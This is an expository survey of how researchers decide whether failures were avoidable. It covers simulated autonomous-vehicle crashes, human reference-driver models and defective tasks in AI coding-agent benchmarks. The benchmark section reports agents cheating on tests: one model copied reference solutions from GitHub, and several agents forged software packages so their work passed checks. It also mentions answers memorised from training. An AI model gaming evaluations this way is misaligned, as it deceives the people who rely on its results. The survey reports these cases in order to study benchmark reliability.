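Researchers who test driving software can avoid the problem of certainty by replaying one crash at a time with a different policy. If the simulator has no randomness, the new policy either hits the other car or misses it.

Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, tested a simple planner, the part of a driving system that decides how to move, in two scenes. In both, the planner's car drove straight through a junction without traffic lights, with another car in front. In one scene, an oncoming car turned right across the path of the planner's car (cars drove on the left, under Japanese rules). In the other, a car came from the side.

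Learned policies drove the other cars. The experiments used one set of 50 policies with similar driving styles and another set of 50 with varied styles. Each policy drove from 300 starting arrangements, which made 15,000 simulations per set in each scene.

After each collision, the researchers rewound the simulation by two seconds, a figure based on human reaction times. They first tried up to 100 other settings of the planner's three adjustable parameters. If none prevented the collision, they handed the car to a substitute policy, which considered 30 random actions at each step and chose the one with the lowest estimated crash risk. The other cars kept running their own policies and could react to the change. If the substitute crashed too, the researchers classed the collision as unavoidable.

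| Scene | Other drivers | Collisions | Avoidable by new settings | Avoidable only by the substitute | Unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 (28%) |
| Right turn | Varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 (10%) |
| Crossing | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 (48%) |
| Crossing | Varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 (34%) |

(Nishiyama and colleagues' text calls 80 out of 235 "about one quarter", but it is about a third.)

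The unavoidable share ranged from 10% to 48%, even though the planner was the same in every row. These percentages therefore depend heavily on the traffic the researchers chose and are not estimates for real roads. The tested car's top speed was only 2 metres per second, and it could brake from that speed to a stop in two seconds. One group of unavoidable collisions happened because another car left its course and drove aggressively towards the tested car.

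The classification could overstate or understate how many crashes were avoidable. The search for new settings benefits from hindsight, since only one setting in 100 has to work, and only for that crash. But the substitute policy was a rough approximation, and a better one might have avoided some of the "unavoidable" collisions. Slowing down five seconds earlier might have prevented others.

A change that prevents one crash may also cause another. In one case, the car in front stopped suddenly on a bend. The planner braked, then accelerated again and hit it, because its field of attention was too narrow. A wider field should have prevented this collision, but Nishiyama and colleagues warn that it could affect the planner's driving elsewhere, so developers would have to weigh the trade-off.

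Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, use a narrower baseline. Their planner, supplied by an industrial partner, lists possible paths, scores each with a weighted cost function and picks the one with the lowest score. They call a collision avoidable if the same planner with different weights would not have crashed. Testers can apply this definition without expert judgement about how a car should drive.

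Calò and colleagues compared a two-stage search, which finds a collision and then looks for weights that prevent it, with a combined search, which looks for the collision and the weights together. The combined search found more avoidable collisions, sometimes when the two-stage search found none. The two-stage search tended to find collisions so severe that no weights could prevent them. Wang (2023) also pairs each simulated crash with a collision-free alternative.

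New weights may prevent one collision but not others, so Calò, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe a later search for weights that prevent several collisions at once in *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*. They also state that no single set of weights is best, and propose a planner that changes its weights as it drives. Such a planner would add policies to the comparison, so some collisions that no fixed weights could prevent might become avoidable.

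A narrow baseline can make many more collisions seem unavoidable. If Nishiyama and colleagues had tried only new settings for the same planner, they would have classed 78 of the 153 right-turn collisions with varied drivers as unavoidable, not 15. The higher number may be more useful to a developer who can only adjust the settings, but a regulator who used it would be counting collisions caused by the planner's design as unavoidable.

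A very capable baseline has the opposite effect. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety*, from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes simulated road users that try to get dangerously close to a driverless car. The paper reports that an ideal driving system could have avoided more than 90% of the resulting accidents by acting two seconds before impact. A model of a careful human driver would probably have avoided fewer.

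Some tests judge whether a crash was avoidable without replaying it. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses language models to generate collisions and labels a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before it, the car had either 5 metres of space to the side or enough space ahead to stop. At 10 metres per second, the formula requires 9.2 metres ahead. This is quick to calculate, but it probably labels too many collisions avoidable, because it allows no time for the car to detect the danger and counts space that was available before the danger appeared.

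Under the same test setup, the avoidable share was 39.8% for the simulator's built-in driver and 84.1% for a learned driving system. The learned system did not necessarily drive worse, because a system that avoided most crashes but failed to avoid a few easy ones could have a high avoidable share and still be safer.

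## Experiments on software agents and defective tasks

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads an instruction, issues commands to a computer and reads the results. Developers compare such agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks. Each task has an instruction, an environment with the files and software the agent needs, and a checker that decides whether the agent succeeded. A recorded failure may come from the agent's choices, but it may also come from an instruction that omits something the checker requires, a checker that rejects correct work, or a tool that stopped responding. A task that no agent could pass adds to the unavoidable risk, like a storm that closes both of the delivery robot's routes.

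### How impossible tasks distort a comparison

Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks are impossible. One agent fails 300 tasks and another fails 100. Both must fail the 60 impossible tasks, so the first fails 240 of the 940 solvable tasks and the second fails 40.

| | First agent | Second agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on all tasks | 30% | 10% | 3 to 1 |
| Failure rate on sound tasks | 25.5% | 4.3% | 6 to 1 |
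| Share of failures due to impossible tasks | 20% | 60% | |

The first agent fails sound tasks six times as often as the second. Including the defective tasks halves this ratio to three, but it hardly changes the difference between the agents' failure rates, which is 21 percentage points on sound tasks and 20 on all tasks.

The distortion grows as agents improve. A developer who decided what to fix by studying the second agent's failures would spend three-fifths of the effort on tasks that the agent could not solve however much it improved. If someone repaired the 60 tasks and they were then as hard as the others, the second agent would pass about 57 of them and the first about 45.

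### What auditors have found

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real problem reports in open-source Python projects. The agent sees the report and the code but not the tests that grade its work. Three experts reviewed each task before the set's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers judged each task, and another team rechecked any problem the engineers reported.

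The reviewers found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only solutions written in a particular way. One task required a program to read type hints, but its tests imported a function, `get_annotation`, that was not named in the instruction. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the instruction.

OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 defective tasks are 16% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out 362 tasks. Tasks that o3 solved reliably are unlikely to have overly strict tests, but some could have overly lenient ones.

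OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

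Some of the broken tasks could still be passed. The best models were already passing 80.3% of all tasks, so if 27.4% were broken, these models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark, or 14.4% by the engineers' count. Some of those tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. Models may also have guessed the missing requirement or found the answer. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

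Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the total. This is about twice OpenAI's estimate, but it includes 223 tasks where they changed only grading files, often to stop the checker from running irrelevant tests. The share of defective tasks therefore depends heavily on how serious a flaw must be to count.

Auditors of other benchmarks have found similar problems:

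- Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found errors in 15 of 45 tasks that ask an agent to reproduce the results of scientific papers. They say these were hard to notice earlier because weaker agents did not get far enough to run into them.
- *Veritas* (2026) tested checkers by running them on deliberately chosen answers. In a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, the checkers for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one.
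- *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes only seven recorded failures, or 4.7%, to broken tasks, such as those that relied on a dead search engine. This is a share of failures rather than of tasks, so it is not directly comparable with the other figures.

A defect in a task does not necessarily change an agent's score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found a faulty tool check in the grading of 1,135 of 2,285 tasks, but ten replays changed no verdicts. The replays are weak evidence that the faulty check was harmless, because they used reference solutions instead of real agents' runs, and in five of them the verdict could not have changed.

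### Repairing tasks and running the agents again

To find out how much a defect matters, researchers can repair the task and repeat the test. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, did this for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They found defects in 28 tasks. In 57% of these, the instruction and the checker disagreed. In 43%, something outside the task had changed since its release, such as a software package or a web page. In 29%, the environment had too little memory, time or other resources. (Some tasks had more than one defect.)

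Nineteen agents attempted both the original and the repaired versions of the tasks. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and some agents moved by up to three places, but the overall ranking stayed much the same. The two weakest agents scored lower after the repairs. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so these agents could rarely benefit, and some repairs had made the checkers stricter.

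Dan and colleagues provide especially clear evidence that bad instructions caused failures. They list 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every agent they tried had failed the same 18 of these tasks before the repairs, and all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18 afterward. In one task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", but a reasonable reading of the instruction gave "Sample.app". The researchers added the missing rule to the instruction and did not change the test.

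Time limits are harder to classify. On the repaired Terminal-Bench, more than half of failed runs ran out of time. An agent's speed depends partly on its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. With the standard limits, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one harness than in another, but most of the gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long. Whether the agent in the slower harness could do the tasks depends on how much delay is acceptable, as with the robot that waits for a calm day. Where resources were too tight, Buchanan and colleagues set a minimum instead of trying to find the right limit, generally allowing at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and checker needed.

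The machines that run the test also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

*Context2Agent Bench* (2026) assigns blame for such problems in a fixed order. It first excludes cases with service outages, test environment timeouts or checker errors, and only then considers mistakes by the agent. The rule is easy to apply, but it could excuse an agent that caused a timeout itself. Nadgir and colleagues instead looked at what was happening when time ran out. They attributed 14 of 17 timeouts to agents that kept trying fixes that did not work, and the other three to slow processes in the environment.

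### Prefix values

Even on a sound task, it can be hard to tell where an agent went wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measure this by resuming a failed run from its intermediate steps. A *prefix* is everything that happened up to a given step, and its value is the probability that the same agent would succeed if it continued from there with its remaining steps:

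loss at step t = value of the prefix before step t − value of the prefix after it

In a failed run, the value starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero, so the losses add up to that rate. This resembles the earlier split into skill and luck, with the agent's own habits as the reference policy. Suppose an agent normally solves a task 60% of the time. In one failed run, the value stays at 60% for twelve steps, drops to 10% at step 13 and later reaches zero. Step 13 then accounts for five-sixths of the loss.

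Shen and colleagues resumed a run by repeating its recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and checking that every result matched. They discarded about a quarter of the runs because the results differed. For the rest, they resumed the agent eight times from regularly spaced steps, then made more attempts around the largest drops. Each failed run needed 331 resumed runs on average.

Their main agent, which used the open model Qwen3.6-27B, attempted 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks eight times each and succeeded in 68% of attempts. They selected 47 failed runs, all from the 21 tasks that the agent solved between two and six times, because an agent that nearly always fails a task has little chance of success to lose. In 17 of these runs, a single drop in the agent's chance of success made up at least half of the total loss, which the researchers call a cliff. In the other 30, the agent's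 chance of success fell over several steps.

The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through a run, and usually no later than the agent's first change to the code. In one run, the agent was investigating a spacing bug in a plotting library. At step 6 it decided that the problem was in a different part of the program and ran a harmless search command. Of 32 runs resumed from before that step, 9 succeeded, while none of the 32 resumed from after it did. Unlike a fault in policy testing, such a drop doesn't mean that no agent could still have succeeded, because a better one might have abandoned the wrong idea.

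Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to read the transcripts and mark the first mistake. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's measured chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of 188 answers identified the step with the largest drop. This second result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because in simulations the researchers' own procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time.

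A practical test gives better support for the method. In 30 of the runs, the measurements indicated a point where starting again would be better than continuing. The researchers made 240 fresh attempts with only the steps that remained at those points, and 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. This is evidence that the measurements are meaningful, but finding each restart point took many resumed runs, so the method is not yet an efficient way to rescue an agent.

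### "Doomed" tasks and impossible ones

Shen and colleagues call a task "doomed" if the agent solves it at most once in eight attempts. For their main agent, 36 of the 150 tasks were doomed. Whether a task is doomed depends on the agent as well as the task, because the baseline is the agent's own usual performance. An agent compared only with itself has no excess risk on average, however badly it performs.

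The main agent solved eight of the 36 doomed tasks once, so those eight were solvable if the checker was right. It never solved the other 28. A weaker agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, never solved 65 of the same 150 tasks. At least 37 of those 65 must have been solvable, because the main agent solved all but 28 of the 150.

The number of impossible tasks is therefore between 0 and 28. The main agent failed 32% of its attempts, and impossible tasks could account for 0 to 19 percentage points of that. OpenAI's audit suggests that the number of impossible tasks may be well above zero, since a random sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified would include about 25 that the audit found defective. But we cannot tell from these totals which of the 28 tasks are broken, and some defective tasks can still be solved.

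### How to prove that a task can be solved

One way to check a task is to run a known solution and see whether the checker accepts it. Buchanan and colleagues made this a routine check, which catches tasks that have stopped working because a package or website changed. Passing this check does not prove that the instruction is adequate. The reference solution for the type-hint task passes because its author chose the function name that the tests require. The agent is not told that name, so comparing it with the reference solution is like comparing the delivery robot with one that has a weather report.

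A stronger proof is to have someone solve the task using only what the agent is given. Dan and colleagues' engineers corrected instructions after an audit. For each correction, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the corrected text. The team kept the correction only if this solution passed the hidden tests. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on a computer desktop, two people independently complete each task from start to finish.

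Checking whether another agent has solved a task is an easier way to get evidence that the task is solvable. At least one leading system solved each of the 642 tasks in Dan and colleagues' final set, and Terminal-Bench (2026) announced that every task in its repaired version had been solved. But the successful agent may have had help that others lacked. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the instruction did not clearly request, and in its written reasoning GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release history.

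An agent can also pass by cheating. Dan and colleagues caught several agents forging software packages they could not download. The forgeries passed in the agents' own environments but failed when the researchers applied the submitted changes to a clean copy. Cutting off the internet and grading in a clean copy prevent much of this cheating, but not the use of answers a model memorised during training.

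Repeated failure at a task proves much less than success does, because the next agent may succeed. To establish that a task is impossible, an auditor has to find the reason, such as a test that requires a name nobody could infer.

### Testing a suspected cause on new tasks

Even when a task is sound, a failure may reflect a quirk of that task more than a habit of the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends changing the agent, its harness or the environment in a controlled way and checking whether the failure follows the agent's work. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *ProbeAgent*, where they keep the agent the same and change the task.

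Suppose an agent adds up figures from a spreadsheet but stops without saving the report. A language model proposes an explanation, perhaps that the agent tends to stop once it has finished a calculation. ProbeAgent then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change the rest. For example, the agent might have to query a database and save the answer in another format. Another call to a language model judges whether the same error recurs. With at least three siblings, the possible results are:

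- *Agent behaviour:* the error recurs in at least two-thirds of the siblings.
- *Weak:* it recurs in some, but fewer than two-thirds.
- *Task-specific:* it recurs in none.

Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations. Twenty met the standard for agent behaviour, 26 were weak, 48 did not recur in any sibling, and 25 had too few siblings for a result. Of the 94 with enough siblings, about half never recurred and only about a fifth clearly described a habit. The original explanations would therefore often have been wrong as general claims about the agents.

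The test can't establish that an error labeled "task-specific" was really caused by something particular to the original task. The error might fail to recur on the sibling tasks because the original task was unusual, but also because the explanation was wrong, the agent had been unlucky, or the siblings left out the real trigger. The standard for recurrence is also fairly lenient, because an agent gets several attempts at each sibling and one repetition of the error is enough.

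ProbeAgent's tasks can be defective too. Over 1,451 rounds of construction, automatic tests rejected 349 candidate tasks for failing basic checks, such as whether the reference solution passed. An AI reviewer rejected another 638 that had passed, most often because an agent could earn credit through a shortcut. When Huang and colleagues examined 20 of the resulting environments by hand, they still found that six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. This 30% rate is close to OpenAI's estimate for SWE-Bench Pro, although the sample is small.

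In nine of the environments that Huang and colleagues audited, every agent failed but the reference solution passed. ProbeAgent admits a task only if its reference solution passes, so these passes mainly confirm that the environments still worked. The instructions could still omit something that the reference solution's author knew. The same language model also built the tasks, reviewed them, explained the failures and judged whether errors recurred, so a misunderstanding at one stage could easily go unnoticed at the others. A useful independent check would be to have a person attempt a sample of the sibling tasks from the instructions alone.

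## Simulated comparisons with a careful human driver

To judge whether a driverless car should have avoided a crash, researchers usually put a simulated human in its place, because a near-collision in traffic has no reference solution showing what a successful driver could have done, as a software task often does. This *reference driver* is a model of a competent person, with set rules for how quickly they notice danger and how hard they brake. A collision counts as avoidable if the reference driver would have avoided it from the same starting point.

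### Why not compare with the best possible driver?

The safest possible policy is hard to calculate and may also be too slow to be useful. Olleja's doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (2026), gives the example of a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. A child could run out from between them at any moment, and only a very slow car could always stop in time. A target of zero crashes would therefore make ordinary speeds unacceptable on many streets.

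A reference driver avoids this problem by taking human driving as the standard. Olleja adds that driverless cars will replace human drivers, so comparing the two helps show whether the roads would become safer. A standard beyond human ability could also delay the introduction of cars that are already safer than the drivers they would replace.

Unlike excess risk, the difference in risk between a car and a reference driver can be negative, because the car can easily do better. If the reference driver crashes too, a better driver might still have avoided the crash, so "unavoidable" in this research means only that one particular model would have crashed.

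Someone also has to decide how good the reference driver should be. Olleja discusses the option of using a percentile of real drivers' behaviour, such as the 80th. This could work for a single habit, such as following distance, but it becomes very strict when applied to several. If three habits were unrelated, fewer than 1% of drivers would reach the 80th percentile on all of them.

### The Japanese careful-driver model

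The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, a trade body for carmakers, developed one of the best-known reference drivers, and a UN regulation on automated lane-keeping includes a version of it. The model divides a driver's response to danger into four stages:

1. *Noticing the risk.* If another car is moving into the driver's lane, the driver notices once it has moved 0.375 metres sideways.
2. *Judging the risk.* This takes 0.4 seconds, a figure from experiments with people.
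3. *Getting to the brake.* Releasing the accelerator and pressing the brake takes 0.75 seconds, in line with the figure that Japanese police and courts use.
4. *Braking.* The deceleration builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road.

The driver therefore starts braking 1.15 seconds after noticing the danger. If we ignore the time the brakes take to build up, the stopping distance from a speed of v metres per second is:

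stopping distance = 1.15 × v + v² ÷ (2 × 7.6)

Suppose a child appears in the road 20 metres ahead:

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9.6 m | 4.6 m | 14.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 16.0 m | 12.7 m | 28.7 m |

At 30 km/h, the car stops almost six metres short of the child. At 50 km/h, it hits the child at about 41 km/h. Including the time the brakes take to reach full force raises the total stopping distances to 16.5 and 32.7 metres, which does not change either outcome.

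The child and the driver's reactions are the same in both cases, so whether the collision counts as unavoidable depends on the car's speed at the start of the simulation. If the simulation starts when the child appears and the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the careful driver cannot stop in time. If it starts ten seconds earlier, the careful driver might have slowed down on seeing the parked cars. The modelled driver can stop within 20 metres from any speed up to about 39 km/h. To stop for a pedestrian who steps out two metres ahead, it would have to be travelling at less than 6 km/h.

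Whether the collision is avoidable also depends on reaction time. A machine that braked at full force after half a second could stop from 50 km/h in 19.6 metres, just short of the child, and so avoid a collision that the careful human could not.

### Oncoming cars that turn or swerve

The manufacturers' association supplies benchmarks for cars that brake or change lanes in front of the driver, but not for oncoming cars. In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2026 paper from the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, Tran, Riviere and colleagues used the careful-driver model to build a benchmark for two manoeuvres by oncoming cars. In one, the oncoming car makes a U-turn across the tested car's path. In the other, it swerves into the tested car's lane to get around an obstacle and then returns to its own.

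The researchers simulated the careful driver at many speeds and distances and recorded whether it crashed. For example, if the driver is travelling at 20 km/h and an oncoming car at 10 km/h begins a U-turn, the driver stops in time when the car is 16 metres away but crashes when it is 15 metres away. The benchmark therefore labels the first situation avoidable and the second unavoidable.

The careful driver can only brake, so steering might prevent some of the collisions that the benchmark labels unavoidable. (One sentence in the paper applies this warning to the "avoidable" label, which must be a slip.) Tran and colleagues chose braking alone as a minimum standard because any reasonable driving system should be able to do it. Their definition also applies to any system, whereas Calò and colleagues' test relies on changing a planner's weights, which cannot fix a fault in how the car perceives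 other vehicles.

Tran and colleagues then tested real driving software on situations close to the boundary but on the avoidable side, running each one three times. Autoware is an open-source system, variants of which run some public driverless taxis and buses. The other six systems were neural networks that had learned to drive from data. Some of these networks cannot go much faster than 14 km/h, so the researchers tested all six at that speed. The numbers of collisions were:

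| Driving system | U-turns (12 runs) | Swerves (18 runs) | Total (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| LAV | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| TransFuser | 1 | 18 | 19 |
| InterFuser | 6 | 17 | 23 |
| Latent TransFuser | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Late Fusion | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Geometric Fusion | 6 | 18 | 24 |

Autoware and LAV had similar totals but opposite weaknesses, so a benchmark with only one of the manoeuvres would have made one of them look perfect. Autoware also ran in a different simulator from the neural networks, which could explain part of the difference between them.

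At higher speeds, Autoware crashed more often. Tran and colleagues added a shield that brakes hard whenever it estimates that a collision is less than two seconds away. On the same 102 runs, at speeds of up to 40 km/h, Autoware crashed 53 times without the shield and three times with it. This is good evidence that most of those collisions came from Autoware's policy and not from the environment. It does not show how often the shield would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic, where the car behind might hit the braking car.

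The recordings suggest why Autoware needed the help. In one U-turn collision, it predicted 1.7 seconds before impact that the other car would cross several lanes diagonally and leave the road. It corrected the prediction a second later, when little time was left to brake.

In every situation tested, at least one system avoided a collision at least once, which supports the "avoidable" labels. The researchers did not run the situations labelled unavoidable, so we don't know how many of those a better driver could have escaped. They chose situations with little room for error, so the overall result of 176 collisions in 426 runs is not an estimate of a crash rate.

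### Is the careful driver careful enough?

A model of a careful driver should avoid at least the collisions that ordinary drivers avoid. Olleja checked this with near-crashes from a large American study that recorded people's everyday driving. In each case, another car cut in and the real driver avoided a collision.

The careful-driver model generally reacted later than the real drivers, and it crashed in some cases where they had not. Olleja also tested the *fuzzy safety model*, a second reference driver from the same UN regulation. This model brakes gently for small dangers and harder for large ones. It avoided every crash, but sometimes by reacting earlier than a person plausibly would.

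The two models make opposite errors because they use different rules to detect danger. The careful driver waits until the other car has moved a fixed distance sideways, however fast it is moving. The fuzzy model may start to brake whenever the two cars' projected paths overlap, even if the collision would be far in the future.

The test is somewhat biased against the careful-driver model, because a collection of near-crashes excludes drivers who reacted too late and crashed. But the UN regulation describes its reference drivers as "competent and careful", and a model that crashes in situations where ordinary people did not does not seem to fit that description.

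In *Assessing the crash avoidance potential of cut-in crashes*, a master's thesis from the same department at Chalmers, Solin (2025) tested both models on 48 real crashes from Volvo Cars' accident database. In each crash, one car had moved into another's lane. In 13 of them, the car changing lanes started fully ahead and the front of the other car hit it. Solin called these frontal crashes and the other 35 non-frontal.

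Solin also created an ideal driver, meant to outperform any real driver or machine that could only brake. The strongest version brakes at 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared) from the instant the other car begins to change lanes. Solin identified when each lane change began by watching a replay with the other car's future path drawn on the screen, so the ideal driver has the benefit of hindsight, which no real driver has.

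| Driver | Frontal crashes avoided | Non-frontal crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Careful-driver model | 5 of 13 (38.5%) | 0 of 33 |
| Fuzzy safety model | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 0 of 35 |
| Ideal driver | 13 of 13 (100%) | 26 of 35 (74.3%) |

Some totals are lower because Solin left out runs in which a model braked well before the lane change began. If a car slows by 1 metre per second ten seconds before a crash, it will be 10 metres further back when the other car moves over. The simulated crash may then not happen, even though the model never responded to the danger.

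The percentages are rough because there were so few crashes. The 95% confidence interval for the careful driver's 38.5% runs from 18% to 65%. Still, both models are supposed to represent a competent human, and one avoided about twice the share of the frontal crashes that the other did.

The baseline has an even larger effect on the non-frontal results. Both reference drivers ignore cars that are not ahead of them, so they could do nothing about a car that moved over from alongside. Across all the crashes, an investigator would call 41 of 46 (89%) unavoidable using the careful-driver model, but nine of 48 (19%) using the ideal driver.

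When Solin gave the ideal driver a more realistic braking pattern, with a gentle phase before the full force, it avoided 17 of the non-frontal crashes instead of 26. The simulations also left out other traffic, so they could not show whether such hard braking would have caused a collision from behind. But none of the drivers could steer, and steering might have prevented some of the remaining crashes.

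Both theses had some support from industry. Volvo Cars provided Solin's crash data, and the research arm of Autoliv, which makes seat belts and airbags, funded the early part of Olleja's doctorate.

### Too little time or too little space

Some crashes would happen even to a nearly perfect driver. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A case study of unavoidable accidents of autonomous vehicles*, examined 112 accidents from a Chinese database, using videos and computer reconstructions. They imagined replacing one of the vehicles with a driverless car that had near-perfect perception and control, and judged that it could not have avoided 15 of the accidents, or 13%. They sorted these into two types:

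- In a *time-limited* accident, the car cannot stop or steer away soon enough. The time between perceiving the hazard and the collision is typically no more than 1.5 seconds.
- In a *space-limited* accident, the surrounding traffic leaves the car nowhere to go.

A human driver would do worse than Sun and colleagues' hypothetical car in a time-limited accident. The Japanese careful-driver model needs 1.15 seconds to reach the brake, so a warning of 1.5 seconds leaves 0.35 seconds for braking. Braking at full force for that long would slow the car by less than 10 km/h.

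More warning does not necessarily help in a space-limited accident. For example, a car waiting in a queue may detect a truck approaching too fast from behind but be blocked by vehicles in front and on both sides. Better brakes would not help either, so Sun and colleagues conclude that driverless cars will still need features that protect people during a crash.

Both types depend partly on the car's policy. A car has more time if it approaches more slowly and more space if it stops further back in a queue. The 15 accidents were physically unavoidable once the hazard appeared, but some might have been avoidable from an earlier starting point. The researchers also selected suitable cases from the database, so 13% is not an estimate for accidents in general.

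### Re-running fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo's researchers have simulated how the company's car would behave in real fatal crashes. Their analysis depends on who created the danger. A *conflict* is a traffic situation that will end in a collision unless someone changes speed or course. The *initiator* is the road user whose action creates the conflict, and the *responder* is the one who has to react. These roles do not determine legal fault.

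*Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, starts with all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo later ran driverless taxis. An outside engineering firm, which didn't know the work was for Waymo, reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other records.

The researchers then removed road users that Waymo's car could not sensibly replace, such as pedestrians and heavy trucks, and drivers on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour. This left 72 crashes and 91 vehicles, 52 of them initiators and 39 responders. They replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software and adjusted the timing so that the two road users would still approach the same point together. Otherwise, the Waymo car might have avoided a crash merely by arriving a few seconds late.

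| Role of the Waymo car | Simulations | Collision avoided | Collision less severe | Outcome unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

To get a perfect score in the initiator role, the Waymo car only had to avoid doing what the original driver had done, such as speeding or running a red light. The responder results are more informative because the car had to deal with someone else's mistake.

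Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that police records leave some uncertainty about what happened. The simulations cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they cannot reveal crashes that only a machine would cause, such as one due to a failed sensor. They also leave out trips that the human drivers completed safely but the Waymo car might not have, so they may overstate the car's overall benefit.

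### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Police reported that many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were impaired, and others may have been tired or distracted, so doing better than them is a low bar. In 2022, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues therefore added a comparison with a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict") in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. All four authors worked for Waymo.

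NIEON models a driver who is always sober and looking in the right direction. The driver's reaction time depends on how quickly evidence builds up that another road user is doing something unexpected, whereas the Japanese careful driver has a fixed reaction time. Waymo estimated NIEON's reaction times from recordings of real drivers. The modelled driver can brake at up to 8.3 metres per second squared and swerve.

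The researchers set aside the three collisions from behind, which left 36 responder cases. In 20 of these, the Waymo car avoided the crash without an emergency manoeuvre, often because it had detected the danger early and slowed down. In the other 16, it entered a conflict and had to brake or swerve urgently, so the researchers used these cases to test NIEON.

The Waymo car avoided 12 of the 16 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. Compared with the original crashes, the Waymo car reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. All the remaining collisions involved another vehicle turning left across the car's path. NIEON had not begun to react before impact in three of its six collisions. Scanlon and colleagues attribute the Waymo car's better results mainly to its faster response.

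Subtracting NIEON's collision rate from the Waymo car's gives −12.5 percentage points. This favours the car, but the difference amounts to two collisions. It also doesn't show whether a still better driver could have avoided the four collisions that remained.

In April 2026, SAE International, an association of engineers, published the comparison under the same title. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) report the same figures as in 2022, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

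### What the attentive driver inherits

The NIEON model controls the simulated car only after a conflict has begun. Until then, the simulated car repeats the Waymo car's behavior, including its speed and position. Scanlon and colleagues did this to isolate the car's emergency response. If the two cars had been moving at different speeds before the conflict, the researchers could not have told whether a difference in the results came from the speed or the reaction.

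That is a reasonable way to test reactions, but it leaves out much of what makes a driver safe. Scanlon and colleagues state that the model does not account for managing blocked views or slowing down when another road user's intentions are unclear, and they call for a separate reference model of this earlier behaviour. Their results suggest how much it matters, since the Waymo car avoided 20 of the 36 crashes without needing an emergency response. The comparison with NIEON does not show whether a careful human would also have avoided those 20, or would have stayed out of some of the other 16 conflicts.

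One of the Chandler crashes shows the effect of giving NIEON the Waymo car's approach speed. The original driver was travelling just below the speed limit when another car turned left across the road. The Waymo car approached at the limit, so NIEON did too. NIEON did not slow down before the impact, and its estimated risk of serious injury was slightly higher than in the original crash.

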